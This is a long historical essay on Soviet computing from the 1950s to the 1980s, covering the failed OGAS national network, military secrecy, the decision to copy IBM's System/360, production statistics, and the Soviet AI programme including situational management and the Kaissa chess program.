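Before the network's design was ready, the ministries had begun building ASUs, automated management systems that each served one factory, ministry or agency. In 1967 the government ordered 574 of them for 1968–1970: 28 for whole branches of industry, 301 for enterprises and 245 for controlling technical processes. Only 143 were working at the start of 1969, according to Bodrova and Kalinov. By June 1984 the country had built about 6,900, including more than 3,300 at enterprises and about 3,200 in government agencies. Santos Junior's figure for 1985 is much lower, at 1,095 (up from 199 in 1971), probably because it counts computer centres rather than systems.

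Even the party's Central Committee set up its own computer centre (Pivovarov 2023, *From the History of the Central Committee's Information and Computing Centre*). It decided to do so at the end of 1969 or the start of 1970, while Kirillin's commission was still considering how to computerise management across the country.

Incompatible systems take a lot of work to connect later. Suppose each of the 28 planned industry systems used its own code numbers for parts and materials. Each pair of ministries would need a table to translate between their codes before they could exchange records, and connecting all of them would take 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 tables. With a common code, each ministry would need only one table, to translate between its own codes and the common one.

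The shared part of the network grew slowly. Between 1976 and 1985 the country built 21 hub centres, which served more than 2,000 enterprises and organisations. This was about a tenth of the 200 shared centres planned for 1990. Engineers could connect computers over long distances by December 1978, when they exchanged data between machines in Moscow, Riga, Kyiv, Tashkent and Tomsk.

Many of the separate systems were also disappointing. In 1969 Konstantin Rudnev, the minister whose organisations built many of them, reported that the first ASUs had paid for themselves in 18 months to two years. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Kuteinikov judged the whole period much more harshly. A system took five to ten years to design, its owners left much of the equipment's capacity unused, and it did little to improve management. Factory staff often had no idea how the computer centre next door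 worked and did not trust it. Computers also did not simplify the approvals a factory needed. To produce an ordinary flat iron, a manager had to collect more than 60 signatures, according to a passage by Gerovitch in *Cybernetics Behind the Curtain*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter.

### Why the agencies resisted

Contrary to the usual picture of the two superpowers, Peters argues that the Americans built ARPANET through cooperation and well-managed public funding, while Soviet institutions competed with each other like unregulated private firms. P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* reprints an early abstract in which he blames infighting over resources within both the state and the Academy. According to Mamali, he calls the command economy "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice", meaning that several authorities with different standards competed where the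 official chart showed a single chain of command.

Gerovitch puts more weight on information as a source of power. The abstract of his 2008 article, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, says that officials and other groups reshaped the proposals as they passed through the party and government. In Baltic Worlds, he writes that computers threatened the established hierarchy and that agencies stopped the reform through endless reviews and reorganisations. Kuteinikov cites the economist Grigory Khanin, who says that scientists with access to the figures could have discovered huge distortions in the official statistics.

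The two accounts overlap, but they differ on how much resistance to expect inside a single organisation. If competition between agencies was the whole problem, there should have been little. The CIA study found that factories had few local networks and that managers were likely to resist closer integration because it left "little room for error or obfuscation". This supports Gerovitch and fits the bonus rules Berliner described, which gave managers good reason to hide spare capacity.

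Peters's account better explains why agencies built the same things separately. However, competition was not always harmful. Rival laboratories at the Institute of Control Sciences produced excellent theory, but they had a director who could set limits and wanted all of them to succeed. No official below the Politburo had such authority over the Ministry of Finance, Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration together.

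### Could OGAS have worked?

Some of the objections to OGAS were sound. In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use, while the United States had more than 40,000. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reported that Soviet computer production was 22 times smaller than American and that the machines' combined power was 65 times lower. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, Glushkov's partner in planning the network, did not get its first computer until 1967. It had to install the computer in a local school, and the first network it built consisted of two machines.

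Money was also short. Rudnev's ministry was supposed to receive an extra 68 million rubles for construction in 1969 and 1970, but by September 1969 Gosplan had allocated only 12 million. Rudnev also complained about shortages of magnetic tape and punched-card paper. Given these shortages, the government was unlikely to find 40 billion rubles for OGAS.

The calculations were also enormous. Making one product requires others, so a consistent plan for n products means solving n equations, and the standard method takes about n³/3 multiplications. For 10,000 products, that is about 330 billion. A machine performing 2 million operations a second, the top speed planned for the new Soviet computers based on IBM's designs, would need about two days. For a million products, it would need more than 5,000 years. Much faster methods exist for cases where most products are not ingredients of most others,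 and planners could group similar products. But in the 1970s Moscow could at best have calculated a rough plan, not one that covered every product.

Even perfect calculations would have depended on what factories reported, and as long as managers gained by hiding capacity, a faster network would have brought the same false reports to Moscow sooner. Kuteinikov argues that OGAS could have produced exact figures but could not have given people enough incentive to work efficiently or introduce new technology.

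These objections are strong against a system for managing the whole economy, but much weaker against a network for sharing data and computer time. Putting one machine in each of 200 city centres would have taken about one in seven of the computers in use in 1967. If officials had opposed OGAS mainly because it was too ambitious, they could have built this part first. Instead, they built thousands of separate systems, and Gerovitch reports that organisations with a computer refused to share it with outsiders. Poverty explains why the country had few computers, but not why their owners underused them and would not share them.

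### The comparison with ARPANET

ARPANET had a far more modest aim. The US Defense Department wanted computers at different sites to exchange information reliably, which did not require the treasury or the statistical office to change how they worked. ARPANET also used packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces that can travel by different routes, so traffic can continue if a line fails. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters's book, describes the rigid, many-tiered Soviet design as almost the opposite.

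The success of the American network and the failure of the Soviet one therefore do not show that Americans cooperate better in general. A closer comparison to OGAS is Cybersyn, a computer network for managing the economy that Salvador Allende's government built in Chile between 1970 and 1973. Santos Junior judges its results surprisingly good, but Allende's overthrow ended it too soon to tell whether it could have lasted.

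Less ambitious Soviet networks did better. By the first half of the 1980s, the country had a computerised scientific information service with about 100 units. An institute founded in 1982 handled electronic messages and teleconferences between Soviet and foreign researchers. These systems came more than ten years after ARPANET, but they worked and did not threaten any ministry's control over its factories.

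A Soviet equivalent of ARPANET in 1969 would still have needed a sponsor with money, computers and a willingness to connect laboratories that belonged to different agencies. In the United States, the military was that sponsor. The Soviet military also had the resources, but ten years earlier it had dismissed Kitov for proposing to share its computers with civilians. Peters's explanation is therefore more convincing for why the Soviet Union lacked a modest research network than for why OGAS failed, since OGAS might well have failed under any institutions.

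### Planning systems and learning machines

People would write the planning models for OGAS, and computers would apply them to the figures that factories sent in. OGAS was not a learning machine, so its failure is not evidence about the quality of Soviet research on machine learning. Much of that research did not need a computer network. GMDH, for example, could work with a dozen data points and one computer.

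The network plan is connected to neural network research by the data that practical learning systems would have needed. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to predict which parts will fail, and accepts an error rate of up to 10 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of exceeding it. If the engineer's factory can supply only 50 examples, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's formula allows a choice among seven rules. With 169 examples, it allows a choice among a million. Other factories might have hundreds more examples, but ministries that would not share figures with the state's planners were unlikely to share them with researchers.

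False reports would also have been a problem because the theory assumes that the answers in the training examples are correct. A machine trained to predict factory output from managers' reports would have learned to predict what managers reported, and its predictions would have left out the capacity they hid.

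## Military secrecy and the decision to copy IBM computers

The armed forces had priority in using Soviet computers from the beginning. In December 1951, Sergei Lebedev's group of 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kyiv finished the MESM, continental Europe's first stored-program computer. Gerovitch recounts that mathematicians from Moscow soon made long trips to Kyiv to run urgent weapons calculations on it.

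By then Lebedev was also designing a much faster machine, the BESM, at an Academy of Sciences institute in Moscow, while the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction worked on a rival called Strela. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010) describes a review of the two designs in April 1951. Strela's chief designer, Yuri Bazilevsky, argued that his machine could solve every mathematical problem in the Soviet Union within four months at 2,000 operations a second, so nobody needed a faster one. Lebedev replied that Strela was too slow to finish a problem between errors. A calculation of 100 million steps would take Strela 14 hours, but a machine doing 10,000 steps a second would need less than three. If both made an error about every ten hours, only the faster one would usually finish.

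The ministry made the cathode-ray tubes that both Strela and the BESM needed for memory, but it supplied them only for Strela. Lebedev had to use metre-long tubes of mercury instead, which slowed the BESM to about Strela's speed when it started work in April 1953. The BESM got its cathode-ray tubes almost two years later and became the fastest computer in Europe. The ministry built only seven Strelas, and the BESM did not go into production until 1958.

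### How secrecy worked in practice

The ministry also tried to keep computers out of the press. In 1951 Mikhail Lavrentyev, the director of Lebedev's institute, complained to the party that a newspaper article made Soviet computing look ten years behind American. The minister, Petr Parshin, complained to the censors that the same article revealed too much, and they sided with him. Gerovitch suspects that ministry officials used secrecy partly to hide technical details from the Academy. In 1955 an Academy engineer said of the ministry's design bureau, "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one."

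Secrecy also held back teaching. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who ran a department of computing machines at a Moscow institute, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Although he had used only published sources, the censors held the book for two years, and the ministry then would approve it only as a classified publication. In December 1954 an Academy official argued in a secret report that denying the country had computers was almost like denying it had railways. The Soviet Union finally announced its computers in October 1955, at a conference in West Germany, before telling its own press.

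Some closed laboratories produced little that anyone else could use. The engineer Gutenmakher built a computer from magnetic parts at Lebedev's institute, in such secrecy that few people learned how it worked. Malinovsky saw it in 1954 and found it slow and unreliable. Outside criticism might have improved the machine or ended the project sooner, but the laboratory stayed off limits to visitors until it closed in the early 1960s.

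Civilian users had trouble getting computer time as well as information. In 1955 a commission recommended reserving a fifth of the time at the Academy's computing centre for unclassified science, but its members, nearly all defence researchers, mostly ignored it. In 1961 the government moved Lebedev's institute from the Academy to a defence agency, and only the plaque on the front door still identified it as part of the Academy.

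The Moscow research on learning machines, by contrast, was published openly and was soon available in English. Secrecy therefore deprived the field of computers and contact with engineers more than of ideas.

Secrecy also explains less about the 1970s than about the 1950s. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) includes a count of 1,220 known Soviet installations at the end of 1970. Research institutes had 49 per cent of them, and educational institutions another 9 per cent. The CIA thought the military's 2 per cent was probably too low, because it could not see most military machines. But by then many civilian scientists had a computer, and they complained mainly about its quality.

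### The argument over IBM's System/360

In the mid-1960s the American company IBM began selling the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Most computers at the time had their own instruction codes, so a customer who bought a different model had to rewrite the programs. Soviet factories had produced more than 30 models by 1970, and the CIA reported that they built one of the most common, the Ural-2, mostly by hand, with no two machines exactly alike.

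The Soviet Union responded with the ES EVM, or Unified System, which Western analysts usually called Ryad. Its official history dates the decision to copy IBM to December 1969, but Holland (1974) reports in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior Academy official told the journal about it around 1964. Both dates may be right, since the idea had supporters long before ministers agreed to it.

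In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn chose IBM's design as the model. By Malinovsky's account, only Viktor Glushkov, the planner of the national computer network, opposed the choice. That October Glushkov and Boris Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, wrote to the Ministry of Radio Industry that copying would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. Rameev's Ural-11, -14 and -16 were a family of compatible computers, which he had described a year and a half before IBM published anything similar.

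Another option was to work with ICL, a British company that wanted partners to compete with IBM. ICL offered full documentation for its System 4 computers, training for Soviet programmers and joint work on the next generation. IBM could offer none of this because the American government had banned computer sales to the Soviet Union.

The minister of radio industry, Valery Kalmykov, held the deciding meeting on 18 December 1969. Rameev took notes, which Malinovsky reproduces.

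- Mikhail Sulim, Kalmykov's deputy, estimated that it would take 700 people and 2,200 person-years, or just over three years, to master IBM's operating system, the program that runs all the others on a computer. ICL would provide documents and help.
- Sergei Krutovskikh, the project's chief designer, replied that switching to ICL would delay the technical documentation by 18 months to two years or more, and that East Germany had gone too far with IBM's design to start again.
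- Lebedev, who preferred ICL, said that IBM's design was already old and did not suit the largest machines.
- Dorodnitsyn, despite his commission's choice in 1967, now wanted to work with ICL. He thought mastering IBM's operating system would take at least four years and doubted how useful it would be.
- Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, wanted to wait and work with ICL on the next generation.

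Kalmykov chose to copy IBM's computers and proposed asking the East Germans for more help. Sulim resigned, and Rameev asked to leave the project. Lebedev, who was already seriously ill, tried to warn the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that copying would ruin the Soviet computer industry, but he reached only Kosygin's deputy.

### The case for copying

Vladimir Levin, who led the pilot project in 1967, defends the decision in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. His main argument is about software. IBM and its customers had spent thousands of person-years writing programs, while nobody in the Soviet Union, he says, had seriously tried to write a full set of system software. His claim about Soviet software is overstated, because Dorodnitsyn had signed a certificate praising the original operating system of Rameev's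 Urals. But even Malinovsky concedes that the Urals had a limited program library.

Levin also says that Lebedev's institute had its chance when the government put it in charge of the new family in 1966, but that it produced a sceptical report of some 50 pages and then did little. He says the foreign currency for an ICL licence did not arrive in time. If so, the British offer was a less realistic alternative than Malinovsky suggests.

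Both accounts come from interested parties. Malinovsky relies on Rameev, who lost the argument, while Levin was on the winning side. But they agree that the main instructions of ICL's machines matched those of IBM's. By December 1969, then, the choice was largely between copying with a foreign company's help and copying without it, rather than between copying and Soviet originality, as the popular story has it. Levin concludes that the choice hardly mattered because the designs were similar. But the similarity is also a reason to have chosen ICL, which could have supplied much the same design along with people to explain it.

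### What the engineers copied

Soviet engineers copied IBM's architecture, the list of instructions and the way the machine stored data, but not its circuits. Most of the computers used microprograms, stored sequences of small steps that carry out each instruction. A "multiply" instruction, for example, can run as a series of additions and shifts. Machines with different circuits can therefore carry out the same instruction and produce the same answer, so the engineers could use Soviet components. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that no Soviet-bloc model exactly reproduced an IBM model.

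The CIA judged that the engineers learned more from IBM's documents than from its machines. Levin recalls that many Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The Soviet Union also obtained some of the computers secretly, and Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken one from West Germany in the late 1960s. East Germany copied more closely, taking an IBM machine apart and measuring its components. This took at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a long survey of the project in *ACM Computing Surveys*, called the whole family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's.

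### What the copies could do

Planners had hoped to start producing Ryad computers in 1970, but production began only in late 1972. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, an early assessment, put the programme at least three years behind schedule. The Soviet Union and its allies built 10 machines in 1971 and 886 in 1975, and about 1,700 in total over those five years. A deputy head of Gosplan had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000.

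The machines also fell short of their designs, as the CIA's 1977 figures show:

| Model | Speed planned (operations a second) | Speed achieved | Memory planned (characters) | Memory usually installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 20,000 | 15,000–17,000 | 256,000 | 64,000 |
| ES-1030 | 100,000 | 60,000–70,000 | 512,000 | 128,000 |
| ES-1040 (East German) | 380,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 1,024,000 | 256,000 |

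Many IBM programs needed more memory or disc storage than the Soviet machines had, which undermined the main reason for copying IBM computers. Others were designed for American business practices. The Soviet operating system was also not an exact copy, so most IBM programs needed changes before they would run. Users complained of overheating components and frequent breakdowns of printers, tape units and disc drives.

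IBM's software did eventually prove useful, as the supporters of copying had predicted, but later than they expected. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) suggests that the Soviet bloc was by then using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

How far behind the copies were depends on the method of comparison. Rameev matched Soviet models with IBM machines of similar speed, using the stock of computers on 1 January 1989:

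| Soviet model | First built | IBM machine of similar speed | First built | Soviet machines in stock, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 3,396 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 370/145 | 1971 | 1,405 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1,872 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 370/148 | 1977 | 933 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 3031 | 1978 | 1,069 |
| ES-1066 and ES-1086 | 1984 | 3033 | 1980 | 43 |

The one-year gap between the ES-1035 and IBM's 370/138 understates the Soviet lag, because the 370/138 was one of IBM's slower models and IBM had been making the much faster 370/158 since 1973. The CIA compared whole families of computers and found that the Soviet ones arrived seven to eight years after IBM's. It added about four years to account for the number, quality and cost of the machines that ordinary users could get.

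Soviet users also kept old machines for a long time. In 1989 the most common model was still the ES-1022, which was no faster than an IBM machine from 1965. Only about 11 per cent of the stock matched an IBM machine from 1978 or later. Rameev estimated that stoppages and repairs cost the country about 500 million rubles that year.

### Would Soviet designs have done better?

Malinovsky believes that copying gave up a leading position that Soviet designers had won in the 1950s and 1960s. That position was limited to individual machines and did not extend to the industry as a whole. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built about 5,200 computers from 1955 to 1969, before it had produced any copies of the System/360, while the United States built about 90,000.

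The BESM-6, an original design from Lebedev's institute, passed its state tests in 1967 and was the most powerful Soviet computer of its time. The CIA thought the logical design of Soviet computers rather good. But factories had made only 32 BESM-6s by the end of 1970, and the machine could not run at full capacity because it had too little memory, no magnetic discs, and poor tape drives. The same weaknesses later held back the ES EVM.

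Lebedev's institute went on designing its own large computers after 1969, which gives a rough test of what would have happened without copying. Its Elbrus-1 resembled an American Burroughs computer in some ways but was much more ambitious, with up to ten processors working together. Nearly all the machines the CIA heard about had only one processor. In 1985, the institute's computers were still not in the same class as the American Cray-1, which had first gone to a customer nine years earlier.

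Copying was probably not the main cause of the lag, since the institute that refused to copy ended up about as far behind as the ones that did. Copying did guarantee some delay, because engineers could not copy a machine before IBM had released it. It also drove Rameev and Sulim out of the project, and nobody can know what they would have achieved had they stayed.

### Rivalry, components and export controls

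Rivalry between ministries did the clearest damage in the early 1950s, when one ministry withheld the BESM's memory tubes. It mattered less for the ES EVM because the Ministry of Radio Industry ran the whole family. But the Ministry of Instrument Making had its own computers, including minicomputers modelled on American ones. By the early 1980s the Ministry of Electronics Industry, which was Instrument Making's main chip supplier, had decided to make minicomputers too, and the CIA expected serious conflict.

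Poor components explain much more of the ES EVM's trouble. Few suitable integrated circuits were available before 1973, and the military had first choice, which left fewer and worse chips for civilian computers. Engineers also had to use larger magnetic cores for memory than they had planned, and these used more power and gave off more heat.

East Germany also had a planned economy and faced Western export controls, but its ES-1040 was reliable and could run an unmodified IBM operating system. A Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020 failed. The East Germans used American, West German and Japanese components as well as components from communist countries, and they had closer contacts with West German manufacturers. Central planning therefore did not prevent a good copy, but it may have limited production, which was only about 100 machines a year by the end of 1975.

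Western governments coordinated their limits on sales to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. These controls slowed the Soviet Union down. The CIA reported in 1971 that they had kept it from buying the equipment to mass-produce integrated circuits. When it illegally obtained presses for memory cores, it could give its later computers more memory.

But buying a factory did not always help. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete computer memory plant in Yerevan, Armenia. The plant was supposed to produce 120 million bits (about 15 megabytes) a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of the planned output. The shortfall was blamed on the low quality of Soviet metals.

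Export controls also cannot explain the poor support customers received after buying a computer. Many had to install and repair their own machines using superficial manuals full of mistakes, and their repairs sometimes changed the circuits so much that standard programs no longer ran. Factories that earned their bonuses from output had little reason to send out engineers to help.

### Comparing the number of computers

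The 1952 figures below come from a secret report by Lebedev and Keldysh that Gerovitch cites, and the 1967 figures come from the discussions of the national network. The rest are CIA estimates.

| What is counted | Soviet Union | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large digital computers in operation, 1952 | None, 3 under construction | 11, with 10 more under construction | – |
| Computers built, 1955–1969 | 5,200 | 90,000 | 1 to 17 |
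| Computers in use, 1967 | 1,470 | More than 40,000 | 1 to 27 or more |
| Computers built, 1970 | 800 | 16,000 | 1 to 20 |

The CIA's estimates imply that Soviet factories had built more than twice as many computers by 1967 as the 1,470 in use. Scrapped machines and secret military ones may account for part of the difference, or the CIA's estimates may be too high. On any of these counts, the United States had at least 17 times as many computers as the Soviet Union.

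The value of Soviet computer production rose by about 21 per cent a year between 1965 and 1969, slightly faster than in the United States, though from a tiny base. Soviet figures exist for later years, but there are few to compare them with. The country had 13,613 general-purpose computers at the start of 1989. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers of their main series a year by 1982. The American company whose design most of these machines copied had installed almost 100,000 of its own by the end of 1981.

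In the 1950s, when computers were few, the Academy's computing centre ran its BESM and Strela around the clock, and the prime minister himself drew up the weekly schedule. But in 1977 the CIA reported that Soviet computers ran for only 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western users considered 16 to 18 hours or more necessary to justify the cost. Breakdowns and a severe shortage of trained staff account for some of the idle time. Poverty alone does not adequately explain why a country short of computers could not keep the ones it had running.

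### Why bombs and rockets succeeded

The Soviet state tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961, so its institutions could turn science into technology in at least some fields.

Computing never had the kind of high-level committee that ran the main weapons programmes. In August 1945 Stalin put the atomic bomb project under a Special Committee of leading scientists and Politburo members. Similar committees followed for missiles in 1946 and for radar and anti-missile defence in 1947. Each could take people and materials from any part of the economy. The Finance Ministry complained in vain that the directorate in charge of the bomb did not submit accounts. By the end of 1948 the directorate employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers, and had contracts with more than 100 institutions. Secrecy did less harm in these programmes than in computing, because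 the committees could bring together the people who needed to know.

Anyone can also check whether a bomb or a rocket works, but a computer could pass its official tests and still be of little use to a factory that had no programs for it and nobody to repair it. Planners could easily count the computers a plant delivered, and the CIA found that plant managers relaxed their quality standards to reach the planned number.

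Computers also had to work for much longer than rockets. A machine with 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, would get through a whole day without a failure only about 37 per cent of the time. Leaving aside the strain of launch, a rocket with the same parts would get through a 15-minute flight 99 per cent of the time. Components that were good enough for a rocket could therefore be too unreliable for an office computer. Computers were also needed in greater numbers. A few successful rockets were a triumph, but modernising an economy with about 50,000 industrial enterprises required more than a few dozen good computers.

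Lebedev's institute shows how much a powerful customer could achieve in computing. The computer it built in 1958 for the first anti-missile system performed 40,000 operations a second, twice as many as the M-20, the general-purpose machine it finished a few months later. In 1985 the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few.

The CIA judged that even the Soviet armed forces were behind the United States in using computers, and that Soviet weapons designers had often avoided designs that depended on them. Missile defence needed very fast computers, and large command systems needed good magnetic discs, but the country lacked both. The military could take the best chips a factory made, but it could not quickly fix the country's poor chip industry.

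Like other civilian computing, learning machines needed cheap memory, computers that ran every day, and users who would keep improving the programs. A committee like the one that ran the atomic bomb project might have produced an impressive demonstration, but it would have been much less suited to supplying thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories.

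## The official artificial intelligence programme, 1973–1989

Soviet writers used the phrase "artificial intelligence" (AI) for years before the Academy of Sciences recognised AI as a field of research. In 1973 the Academy set up a Scientific Council on AI inside its Committee on Systems Analysis, and in 1974 it added an AI section to Berg's Council on Cybernetics. Germogen Pospelov headed both. He was a retired air force general and a specialist in automatic control who had become interested in managing the economy by computer. According to Kirtchik, getting the new label accepted took vigorous lobbying at the top of the Academy, most of it by Pospelov.

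Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, hosted the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in September 1975. About 220 foreign scientists came, more than 100 from the United States. The international committee included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of American AI. A Soviet participant reported that the American papers were narrow and lacked theory, "but effective". Soviet specialists thought their theory was about as good as the Americans', and better in places. But they saw that they had less money, worse equipment, fewer trained people and fewer applications, and that American researchers were better at sharing their results.

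In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting American centres, including MIT, Stanford, IBM and Xerox. The two countries had been discussing a joint laboratory since 1973. These contacts weakened at the end of the decade, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov.

The field was still small. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists capable of leading AI projects in 1975, and Pospelov estimated that about 250 people were engaged in AI in 1986. The first figure counts only potential project leaders, so the two cannot be used to measure growth. The United States probably had several thousand people in the field. If it had 3,000 to 5,000, that was 12 to 20 times the Soviet number, which is close to its lead in computers. Pospelov was asking for more support when he gave his estimate, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. He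 may also have left out researchers who worked on learning machines under other names.

In 1986 he asked the Academy's leaders for a separate AI council, while telling them that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". They approved the council that September and set it up in 1987 under the Academy's division for computing, which brought AI closer to the electronics industry and ended its dependence on cybernetics. The Academy also recommended reopening university departments of computational linguistics in Moscow, Novosibirsk, Kyiv and other cities, so the country had been closing departments that could train AI researchers. The Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence was founded in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

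### Situational management

The main ideas of the programme came from Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician unrelated to Germogen. He became the association's first president, and Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, calls him the father of Soviet and Russian AI. From the mid-1960s he worked on a method he called situational management, for controlling systems too complicated for equations, such as a seaport or a city. Nobody can write down a single goal for a city and calculate the best way to reach it, and its residents make their own decisions.

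One of his starting points was the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin's work on learning automata. Suppose an automaton can take action A or action B, and has three levels for each. A reward moves it up one level, to a maximum of three, and a penalty moves it down one. A penalty at the lowest level makes it switch to the other action. An automaton at the third level of A therefore switches to B after three penalties in a row. Tsetlin studied groups of automata playing games with one another, and he and his colleagues believed that agents coordinate better through local contacts than through orders from a centre.

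This idea did not fit well with central planning. But in 1984 the Academy's publishing house issued a popular book about it, Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky's *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, so ideology was not a serious obstacle here.

Pospelov's other starting point was psychology. He worked with Veniamin Pushkin, who had studied how railway dispatchers think. Babintseva's *Rules of creative thinking* describes how Pushkin's experiments led him to reject the Logic Theory Machine, a program by the Americans Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, as a model of creative thought. Pushkin and Pospelov argued that such programs treated a problem as a maze, in which the solver picks the best path at each junction. Because real problems do not come with the paths laid out, they proposed a machine called the giromat, which would build a model of its surroundings and work out the possible paths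 itself.

Situational management applied this to organisations by describing them in words and relations. Suppose a port has 20 ships and five berths. The computer might store these facts:

- Ship 7 is waiting for berth 3.
- Ship 12 occupies berth 3.
- Ship 12 has almost finished unloading.

An experienced dispatcher supplies the rule that a ship waiting for a berth should keep waiting if the ship in that berth has almost finished. The computer compares the facts with the rule and suggests the instruction. The rule does not mention any particular ship or berth, so it covers 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 cases.

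Pospelov developed what he called pseudo-physical logics so that the computer could also reason with vague terms such as "very close", "neither far nor close" and "very far". If crane A is very close to crane B, and B is very close to C, the computer can conclude that A is not very far from C. It should not conclude that A is very close to C, because repeating that step along a row of cranes would lead to the false conclusion that the two ends of the harbour are very close together.

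People have to write all the descriptions and rules, which is difficult. A dispatcher may not be able to explain a good decision, and someone has to revise the rules whenever the port changes. A learning machine could in principle find such rules in records of past decisions, if the port had kept enough of them.

Kirtchik finds some applications, or at least experiments, in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but judges the programme much more speculative than American AI. The programme did produce working software. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* singles out DILOS, a system developed under Pospelov at the Academy's computing centre in Moscow, for fully implementing the basic principles of storing and processing knowledge.

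In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov also led a more ambitious project, Granite. It was supposed to connect the separate management systems of Soviet factories and ministries in one network and help planning bodies coordinate their decisions. Users would work with written descriptions as well as numbers. This might have made the network easier to use, but it would not have given the ministries any new reason to share their information, and their reluctance to do so had already obstructed Glushkov's network.

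### What did not count as AI

Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Aizerman did not belong to the AI bodies or take part in the international AI congresses held in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The Academy classified work like theirs as "adaptive systems" or "bionics", which had its own section in the Council on Cybernetics.

Part of the reason was intellectual, since both Pospelovs wanted computers to work with meaning and common sense and did not think statistics could supply either. But AI's leaders were also competing for recognition with economic cybernetics, systems analysis and other fields that promised to improve Soviet management, so they needed to show that they offered something different.

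The two groups had been closer in the 1960s. Every winter from 1961 to 1970, researchers met at Komarovo, a resort near Leningrad, for a school on automata and pattern recognition. Mikhail Bongard, whose program later helped to find oil, organised the school. Participants remembered it as a main source of the ideas about decentralised control that Dmitry Pospelov used. Tsetlin's automata were learning machines too. The later division therefore arose partly from how the Academy organised its councils, as well as from differences in ideas.

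### Kaissa and Pioneer

The programme's leaders also refused to count Kaissa, the most successful Soviet chess program, as AI. Mikhail Donskoy, Vladimir Arlazarov and their colleagues began writing it in about 1970 at the Institute of Control Sciences, where Vapnik and Aizerman worked. In 1974 Kaissa won all four of its games at the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm, according to the Computer History Museum's *Misha Donskoy at the World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm*.

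Kaissa won by searching through every legal move, every reply, and so on to a certain depth. A typical position offers about 35 moves, so searching four moves ahead, two for each side, can mean examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kaissa* describes two of the techniques that made this manageable. Kaissa stored the board as strings of 64 bits, one for each square, which let the computer compare whole sets of squares in a single operation. It also used an early form of null-move pruning, in which the program skips one side's turn and spends less time on the position if that side is still doing very well.

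Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and electrical engineer, wanted his program, Pioneer, to think like a master. Masters consider only a few moves in each position but follow them far ahead. If a program considered only three moves each time, it could look ten moves ahead by examining 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, positions. This works only if the three include the best move. Even if they do 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through ten moves without missing the best one is only about 60 per cent.

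Botvinnik described a master's play as a control system with three levels, which was close to the official idea of AI. With help from mathematicians and support from the government, he worked on Pioneer until a few years before his death in 1995, but it never became a complete, competitive program. In 1979 he proposed using its method to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy up to 25 years ahead.

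The comparison reflects poorly on the official programme, which excluded the winning approach and admired the one that failed. However, four games are a small sample, and a method that suits chess may not suit a seaport, where nobody can list every possible action.

The chess program Kaissa ran in Stockholm on an ICL 4/70, a British computer from the range that the Soviet government had decided in 1969 not to copy. The Soviet computer chess effort broke up in the early 1980s, according to the IT History Society's *Mikhail Donskoy* (2015), and Donskoy turned to databases.

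### START and the Japanese challenge

In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project, expected to cost $850 million, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with users in everyday language. According to *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the United States, Britain and the European Community responded with programmes of their own, and the Soviet Union responded with START.

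*Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993), a dissertation based partly on interviews with the engineers, gives the fullest account. Early in 1983 three AI researchers, Alexander Narinyani, Viktor Bryabrin and Enn Tyugu, began planning a joint programme. They brought in Vadim Kotov, a computer scientist in Novosibirsk who was close to Guriy Marchuk, the head of the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT). Kotov wanted to concentrate on new computers and use AI problems to test them. The four kept the project small and avoided military money, which they thought would bring more bureaucracy and less freedom.

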